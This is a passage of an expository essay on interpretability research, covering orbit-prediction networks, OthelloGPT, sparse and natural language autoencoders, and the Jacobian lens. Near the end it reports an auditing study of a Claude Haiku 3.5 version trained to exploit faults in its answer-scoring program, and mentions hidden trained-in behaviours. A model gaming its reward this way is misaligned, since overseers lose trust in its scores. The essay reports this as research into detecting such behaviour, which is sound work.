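A transformer has no component that is supposed to be the force, so the team could not simply take one out and fit a formula to it. They developed a test called an inductive bias probe, which gives a trained model a small amount of new information and examines how it extrapolates. For example, suppose a model learns that a force is 8 at distance 1 and 2 at distance 2. If it tends towards Newton's law, it should predict 0.5 at distance 4, because doubling the distance divides the force by four. A model that extended a straight line through the two points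 would predict −10, a strong push in the wrong direction. Both fit the information they were given, and only the extrapolation distinguishes them. (These numbers are invented.)

The transformer's extrapolations did not tend towards Newtonian mechanics. Symbolic regression on its force predictions produced a law that Vafa and colleagues call nonsensical.

| | Lemos and colleagues | Vafa and colleagues |
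|---|---|---|
| Physics built into the network | Newton's second and third laws, and a place for each mass | None of these |
| Predicted orbits | Close to the real ones | Accurate |
| Where the team looked for the force | In the part designed to compute it | In the trained model's predictions of force |
| Formula from symbolic regression | Newton's law of gravitation | A nonsensical law |

The two studies differ in too many ways to count as a controlled experiment, and the transformer may contain some information about forces that this test didn't detect. But the result refutes the idea that a network must learn the force law to predict orbits accurately. The difference also matters in practice, because Vafa and colleagues found that models that did better on their probes also did better at new tasks that depended on the same underlying mechanics.

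They end by asking what the model's extrapolations tend towards, if not a known theory. The model may have learned a collection of local rules that work for ordinary orbits, which would also explain why its force law makes no sense. Someone who believes that networks have concepts beyond human understanding might suggest instead that it learned an unfamiliar but valid physics, but that explanation is more complicated.

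### Retraining the transformer

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) takes up the same problem and examines how to repair the transformer. One fault was that the transformer treated each position as a separate symbol, so before training even neighbouring points were unrelated. With enough data it might have learned which points were close together, but it never fully developed a good map of space. The paper therefore argues for building in smoothness, so that the network represents nearby positions similarly from the start.

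How much of the past the transformer could use also determined which model it learned. It learned a model based on forces when it could use only a short stretch of the orbit. With a long stretch, it learned a model like that of Johannes Kepler, who described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them.

This makes sense, because a network that has seen much of an ellipse can simply continue the curve. A network that has only the last two positions can't recognise the ellipse, and has to use something like

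next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × (time step)²

A planet that has moved from 10 to 12 would next reach 14 if no force acted on it. If it reaches 13 instead, a force has pulled it back by 1. To predict that pull, the network must have learned how the force depends on position.

The Kepler-like model correctly describes the orbit of a single planet around a star as an ellipse, but it has no rule for what happens when a second planet comes close and pulls the first one off its ellipse. Accurate predictions of simple orbits can't show which of the two models a network has learned.

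### Structure supplied by the designers

In the orbit studies, a readable law appeared where designers had supplied part of the structure. The network built by Lemos and colleagues falls between Deep Blue and AlphaZero on the range from hand-written to learned. Its designers wrote the overall equation by hand, with named places for mass and force, and training filled in the rest. Because they knew what the function f was for, they knew where to look for a law and what its inputs meant.

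The mathematicians also supplied structure by choosing the inputs. The knot network received measurements that experts had defined over decades, and natural slope is a combination of three of them. He and colleagues stress that their discovery depended on how they represented the curves and averaged them. If the knot network had received only pictures of knots, it might have predicted the signature equally well, but a list of important pixels would be unlikely to have led anyone to the cusp.

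This help also limits what people can find. In the orbit network, f received only masses and displacements, so no formula fitted to it could have included a force that depends on speed. If two bodies had pulled on each other unequally, the network would still have had to fit the data with equal forces. Samuel's checkers program had the same limitation because its list of factors was fixed.

Networks don't always need built-in physics. The modular-addition network received its numbers as arbitrary symbols and still learned a method that researchers could write down, though only when training favoured small parameters. Restricting a transformer to the recent past assumes much less than building in Newton's second and third laws, and physicists might reasonably make that assumption about a system they don't yet understand. But the researchers who imposed this restriction knew which law they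 hoped to find. To find an unknown law, they would have to train networks under several restrictions and test the resulting formulas on cases where their predictions differ.

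## Whether the reading tools can be trusted and what they add

The orbit team built a place for the force into its network. Most researchers can't do the same for the answer they are looking for, so they have to rely on general tools such as probes and sparse autoencoders, which produce results whether or not a network contains anything interesting. Critics doubt that these results describe what the network computes. They also question whether people learn more by reading a network than by studying its data directly.

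### Information that a network carries but doesn't use

Suppose a network judges from a photograph whether a banana is ripe, and one of its layers has only two activations. The first, a₁, measures how brown the skin is, and the second, a₂, measures how bright the room was. The next layer calculates 3a₁ + 0a₂. A probe for brightness would read a₂ and be right every time, although brightness has no effect on the answer. Real networks carry a lot of unused information like this, because information in the input tends to pass from layer to layer unless training favors removing it.

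A probe can also succeed when the network has no separate record of the property. If people had photographed most of the brown bananas in dim kitchens, a probe could predict the brightness fairly well from a₁ alone.

Changing the activations shows the difference. Raising a₂ from 0 to 5 does not change the banana score, while raising a₁ from 1 to 2 adds 3. Researchers do the same to whole directions in real networks, but they need to interpret the results carefully. Large changes cause general disruption, and removing a direction may have no effect because the network holds the same information elsewhere.

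### A network whose board anyone can reconstruct

Researchers can check their tools against known answers in the board game Othello, because replaying a game's moves shows what the board should be. Two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and a player flips any line of the opponent's discs trapped between two of their own. OthelloGPT, the network that seems to track the board with many local rules, is a small transformer trained only on lists of moves. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a version with eight layers and 25.3 million parameters, trained on 20 million games of random legal moves.

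Researchers can use probes to recover the board from the network's activations. They have also edited the network's record of the board and changed its next move in the expected way, which is evidence that the network uses this record to choose moves.

The results depended heavily on which distinction researchers tested for. Simple linear probes did badly at identifying whether a square held a black or a white disc. In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed that such probes worked very well at identifying whether the disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network had organised the board differently from the people studying it. The difference is easy to understand once pointed out, but a researcher who had tested only for colour might have concluded that the network had no simple record of the board.

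Sparse autoencoders don't need a question, so they should avoid this problem. But in an early test, reported in 2024, Robert Huben and colleagues found only 9 of 180 board-state features, a total that fits three possible states for each of the 60 squares outside the centre. Probes had already shown that the information was there, so the autoencoder had missed most of a structure that the network used. Later designs did much better, and Cao and colleagues can read board positions from theirs. But researchers could tell how much the first ones missed only because they already knew the board.

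A readable board doesn't guarantee that the network understands the game, either. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work by Vafa and colleagues on a version trained on real championship games. That network sometimes predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. It probably relied on statistics of the games it was trained on.

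Cao and colleagues searched the network's activations for the rules of the game as well as the board. Their probes accurately distinguished legal moves from illegal ones. They also tried a method without labels, which measures how much the activations change from one turn to the next. It detected illegal moves with an AUROC of about 0.68 on the raw activations and about 0.75 on the features of the best of eight sparse autoencoders. Part of that gain may come from selecting the best autoencoder. The team has not yet tested whether changing these activations would make the network break a rule.

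### Interpretable features from random networks

Most networks have no known structure, such as a game board, to check features against, so researchers judge a sparse autoencoder by whether its features look meaningful. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked how well an untrained network would do by this standard.

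Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained others on versions of the same models with random parameters. As a further control, they replaced the numbers for each input word in the trained models with fresh noise every time the word occurred.

To score each feature, the team had a language model read passages that activated it and write an explanation, such as "words expressing surprise". The model then used the explanation to judge whether the words marked in other passages activated the feature. The team did this for 100 features from each autoencoder and summarised the results as an AUROC.

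| Network | Score for explanations | Range of words that activate a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | High | Grows in later layers |
| Random parameters | About as high in the larger models | Stays narrow |
| Trained, with noise as input | Near chance | Wide throughout |

The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of the random and trained networks about equally well. One common test replaces a network's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measures how much worse the network then predicts text. This test can't compare the two networks, because the random one predicts text very badly even with its original activations.

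Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure may come from the text. Even a random network gives a rare word like "serendipitous" a distinctive pattern of activations. The layers scramble this pattern but leave it distinguishable from those of other words, so the autoencoder can recover it. Their experiments with artificial data suggest that random layers may also make their inputs look sparser than they were. Either way, the feature is easy to explain even though the network has learned nothing.

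The last column of the table shows how wide a range of words each feature responds to, which the usual scores missed. The team measured this range by entropy, as McGrath and colleagues did for chess openings, so a feature that responds to only one word scores zero. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as it should if later features are more abstract. But the noise control had high entropy too, so responding to a wide range of words doesn't prove that a feature represents an abstract concept.

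Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that sparse autoencoders have found something learned, not that they find nothing in trained networks. Earlier studies had also found clear differences between trained and random networks. Explanations scored much better on a trained one-layer transformer than on a random one, and the gap is visible in the smallest Pythia models. In chess, sparse autoencoders recovered far more meaningful structure from a trained network than from a random one. Heap and colleagues think chess differs from language because a useful chess concept, such as a fork, doesn't correspond to a rare item in the input.

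A feature that appears in a network with random weights may still reveal a real pattern in the data. But training contributed nothing to the discovery, and a simpler analysis could probably have found the same pattern.

### Translating activations into sentences

Labelling thousands of features is slow, and the labels are often vague. A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, avoids this step by using ordinary English in place of the learned dictionary of features (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026).

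Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the language model they want to study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a list of activations **h** and writes a short text about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to recover **h**. Training reduces

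average of ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖²

where **ĥ** is the reconstruction. The team reports the share of the variation in **h** that survives the round trip, calculated in the same way as r² for a probe. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Anthropic, where the team works, explains in its summary that nobody can check an explanation directly, because nobody knows what an activation encodes. The team uses reconstruction instead, which is a reasonable substitute because a text unrelated to the activations would be useless to the reconstructor.

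The team was able to confirm some of the method's findings. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and often before anything in the question suggested it. The team therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an answer left in its original language, and they later found such examples. This was useful and new to the model's designers, though it concerned their own training data.

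Editing an explanation tests whether the model uses what the explanation describes. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", the team changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. If the change was strong enough, the model usually ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead. But the steering worked cleanly only about half the time.

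### Explanations that identify an activation and still get it wrong

These explanations also contain made-up details. For a passage about Korean history, one wrongly stated that the text mentioned a chronicle called the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, so they advise reading the explanations for themes. They also found that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the explanations for several neighbouring words.

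*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) traces the problem to the training objective, which checks that a text contains enough to rebuild the activations but doesn't penalise false additions. For example, an explanation might correctly mention a poem about a rabbit and falsely add that the poet was Scottish. If the reconstructor ignores nationality, the objective doesn't penalise the error. In practice the reconstructor offers some protection, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. However, the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

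*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured how much protection this kind of check gives. The check identified the true explanation in all 320 comparisons with explanations of other activations. When the alternative was a fluent explanation of the same activation with one, two or four claims falsified, the check identified the true one only 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So an explanation can contain plenty of information about an activation without giving readers a good way to spot its mistakes.

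More training doesn't necessarily make the explanations more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training in their Claude models. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that explanations for other models became more useful during training but also gained unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that scores on all their tests improved early in training, but some got worse after long training.

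Chen proposes judging an explanation by the whole range of activations that fit it, rather than by one best guess. For example, an activation might be 0 half the time and 2 the other half under one explanation, but follow a bell curve around 1 with the same spread under another. Both explanations have a best guess of 1 with the same average error, so the original method can't distinguish them. Chen's version can, and it slowed the growth of unsupported details without losing the gain in usefulness.

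### J-space and the words a model is ready to use

Another Anthropic team starts from the words that activations make a model more likely to produce. Gurnee and colleagues introduced this tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer they calculate

J = average of ∂**h**_final / ∂**h**

Here **h** is the list of activations at one word, and **h**_final is the list at the last layer, for that word or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in **h** affects **h**_final. The team averages it over a thousand passages to get J, which therefore reflects a general tendency rather than one context. Multiplying **h** by J, then applying the step that normally turns the last layer into words, gives a ranked list of the words that the activations tend to promote, now or later.

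Each word in the vocabulary thus gets a direction, and only a few of these directions are strongly active at once. The team uses the term "J-space" for the activations that such small combinations of directions can produce. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in any layer.

Swapping one of these directions for another shows what the model uses the original direction for. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues describe an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. When "Spanish" was swapped for "French" in the J-space while the model processed a Spanish passage, it named French as the language and gave the franc as the old currency, but kept writing in Spanish. Since the same information affected one task and not another, a researcher who claims that a network uses a representation should also say what the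 network uses it for.

In the same commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports that his group replicated the main claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model. He expects the lens to miss concepts and produce many false positives, and thinks it is better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

J-space is a finding about language models and adds nothing to what we know about Spanish or the franc. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache do find it informative about the brain, because it resembles their theory of conscious access. They propose checking whether neurons in the prefrontal cortex use a similar code, with overlapping patterns instead of dedicated cells. Finding such a code would be a discovery about the world, but only experiments on brains could establish it.

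### What a tool that answers in words can miss

Both tools turn activations into human language, which is convenient but limits what they can find. The basic Jacobian lens has one direction for each token, usually a word or part of a word. Nanda points out that a model may well have a direction for twenty-two even if its vocabulary contains only single digits. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the raw sequence of a fluorescent protein, the lens returned words for what the protein does. That is impressive, but it was possible only because biologists had already named the function. An unfamiliar property of proteins would at best produce a list of loosely related words.

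Natural language autoencoders are less restricted, since a paragraph can describe something that has no name. But the verbalizer first learns from summaries written by another Claude model, and keeps their style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that some information may be impossible to put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour trained into a model.

A reconstruction score of 0.7 means that the reconstruction from text misses 30% of the variation. The missing part may be noise, details too numerous for a short text, or something people have no words for, and the score can't distinguish these. Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for structure before asking what it means, and the missing part might be a good place to start that search.

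### Known concepts and unknown ones

By 2025 several studies had found that sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods at practical tasks, such as detecting a given concept or steering a model towards it. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues (2025) accept these results but argue that sparse autoencoders should be used to find concepts nobody has specified in advance instead.

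Someone who wants to detect flattery can collect flattering and plain answers and train a probe to tell them apart. A sparse autoencoder learns its features without such labels, so its closest feature will probably fit flattery less well. The autoencoder is more useful when nobody knows what to look for, because it produces a list of thousands of candidate features, which is valuable even if many of them are imperfect.

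Their main evidence comes from HypotheSAEs, a method the same group developed for text. Suppose a researcher has many news headlines and the number of clicks each received. The method uses an existing language model to convert each headline into a list of numbers, then trains a sparse autoencoder on these lists. It selects the autoencoder's features that best predict clicks, and another language model describes them. One description might be "mentions being surprised or shocked", which people can test as a hypothesis on new headlines.

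The method matched the patterns planted in artificial data better than its rivals did, by at least 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. On real data, it produced about twice as many statistically significant hypotheses, using between a tenth and a hundredth of the computing power of recent methods based on language models.

These results are good evidence that sparse autoencoders are useful for searching, but weaker evidence that the network had learned something people didn't know. The network provided a useful way to describe headlines, but the link between those descriptions and clicks came from the data. The rival methods also relied on language models, so the comparison was between different ways of using networks. Because a language model describes the features in ordinary words, the method also has the same blind spot as the tools above.

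### Naming a pattern in mug shots

The economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) did more to check what a pattern was. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* studies judges in North Carolina who decide whether to jail defendants before trial. By law, they are supposed to consider the risk that a defendant will flee or commit another crime. Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a network to predict the judges' decisions from the defendants' mug shots.

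The face alone accounted for up to half of the predictable variation. The jailing rate was about 20 percentage points higher for the quarter of defendants whose faces gave the highest predictions than for the quarter with the lowest. The gap between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only about 5 points.

The network might have just picked up age, sex or race, so Ludwig and Mullainathan controlled for known factors by comparing people who were alike in those respects. If, hypothetically, judges jailed 30% of the high-prediction defendants and 15% of the low-prediction ones among men of the same age and race facing the same charge, those factors couldn't explain the gap. The economists used a statistical model to control for many factors at once. These included traits that psychologists already knew to influence people's reactions to faces, such as how attractive or trustworthy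 someone looks. Much of the network's signal remained after these controls.

To find out what it was, they trained a second network to generate realistic faces from a list of numbers **z**. They changed the list step by step in the direction that raised the prediction:

new **z** = **z** + ε ∇m(**z**)

where m(**z**) is the predicted chance of jail for the face that **z** produces, and ε is a small number. Subtracting the last term instead lowers the prediction. The result is a pair of artificial faces that look like the same person but have different predictions. The procedure also kept characteristics such as race and age from changing, because otherwise the pairs would have displayed what everyone already knew.

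Participants looked at these pairs, guessed which face had the higher prediction, and learned whether they were right. They then described the difference in their own words. Many wrote that one face was better groomed. The economists repeated the procedure while holding grooming constant, and people then said that one face was heavier or fuller.

The labels people gave to artificial faces might be wrong, so the final step was to test them on real ones. Other participants rated real mug shots for grooming and fullness of face without seeing the predictions. Judges had jailed well-groomed and full-faced defendants less often, and the known factors didn't explain the difference. Neither the public nor court experts seem to have known about these patterns.

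The study doesn't prove that grooming itself sways judges. A well-groomed defendant may also be sober, speak more politely, or have family who turn up to court, and mug shots can't separate the effects of these from the effect of grooming. But the economists present their results as hypotheses, which other researchers can now test by experiment.

Nobody labelled activations in either network. As in the knot project, the researchers needed access to the parameters to calculate derivatives, but people interpreted the results by looking at pictures. The two names are everyday words for traits, and the discovery was that those traits mattered in court, much as the Alzheimer's classifier led to a new use for fragment length. Researchers could have asked people to rate the mug shots for a hundred ordinary traits without using a network, so Davis's criticism of the knot project applies here too.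 However, the network did show that something in the faces was worth explaining.

### The same data with and without the network

The closest thing to a fair comparison is a test of natural language autoencoders by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. They had an AI agent work out why a model behaved oddly, and varied which tools the agent could use. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed faults in the program that scored its answers. It had learned about these faults from documents describing a made-up Oxford study.

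Reading the network was most useful when the training data were missing or hard to search. Without the data, agents that had the natural language autoencoder could identify the cause, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. When agents could search only the collection that contained the made-up documents, searching alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. When the team also let agents search the data from later training, they tended to search in the wrong place, and the autoencoder helped again.

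This was a search for a planted secret written in plain English, unlike the patterns scientists look for. A study of discovery would need several teams with the same data, money, time and expertise. One group of teams would use ordinary statistics and could not train or consult the network. A second would have the network's predictions, and a third would have its activations and the tools for reading them. Comparing the second and third groups would test Goodfire's claim that interpretability reveals things that outputs alone don't. If possible, a fourth group would unknowingly receive activations from a random network, to show how many ideas come from having interesting features to look at.

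Each team would submit a fixed number of hypotheses before anyone tested them. Judges who didn't know which team had written a hypothesis would check it against new measurements and search the literature for earlier versions. Training the network would count as part of the effort, unless someone had already trained it for another purpose.

One team of each kind would not be enough. Suppose six of 20 hypotheses held up for a team that could read the network and three of 20 for a team that couldn't. Even if access made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 45% of the time. If the teams with access failed, the network might still contain new knowledge in a fractured form that their tools couldn't piece together.
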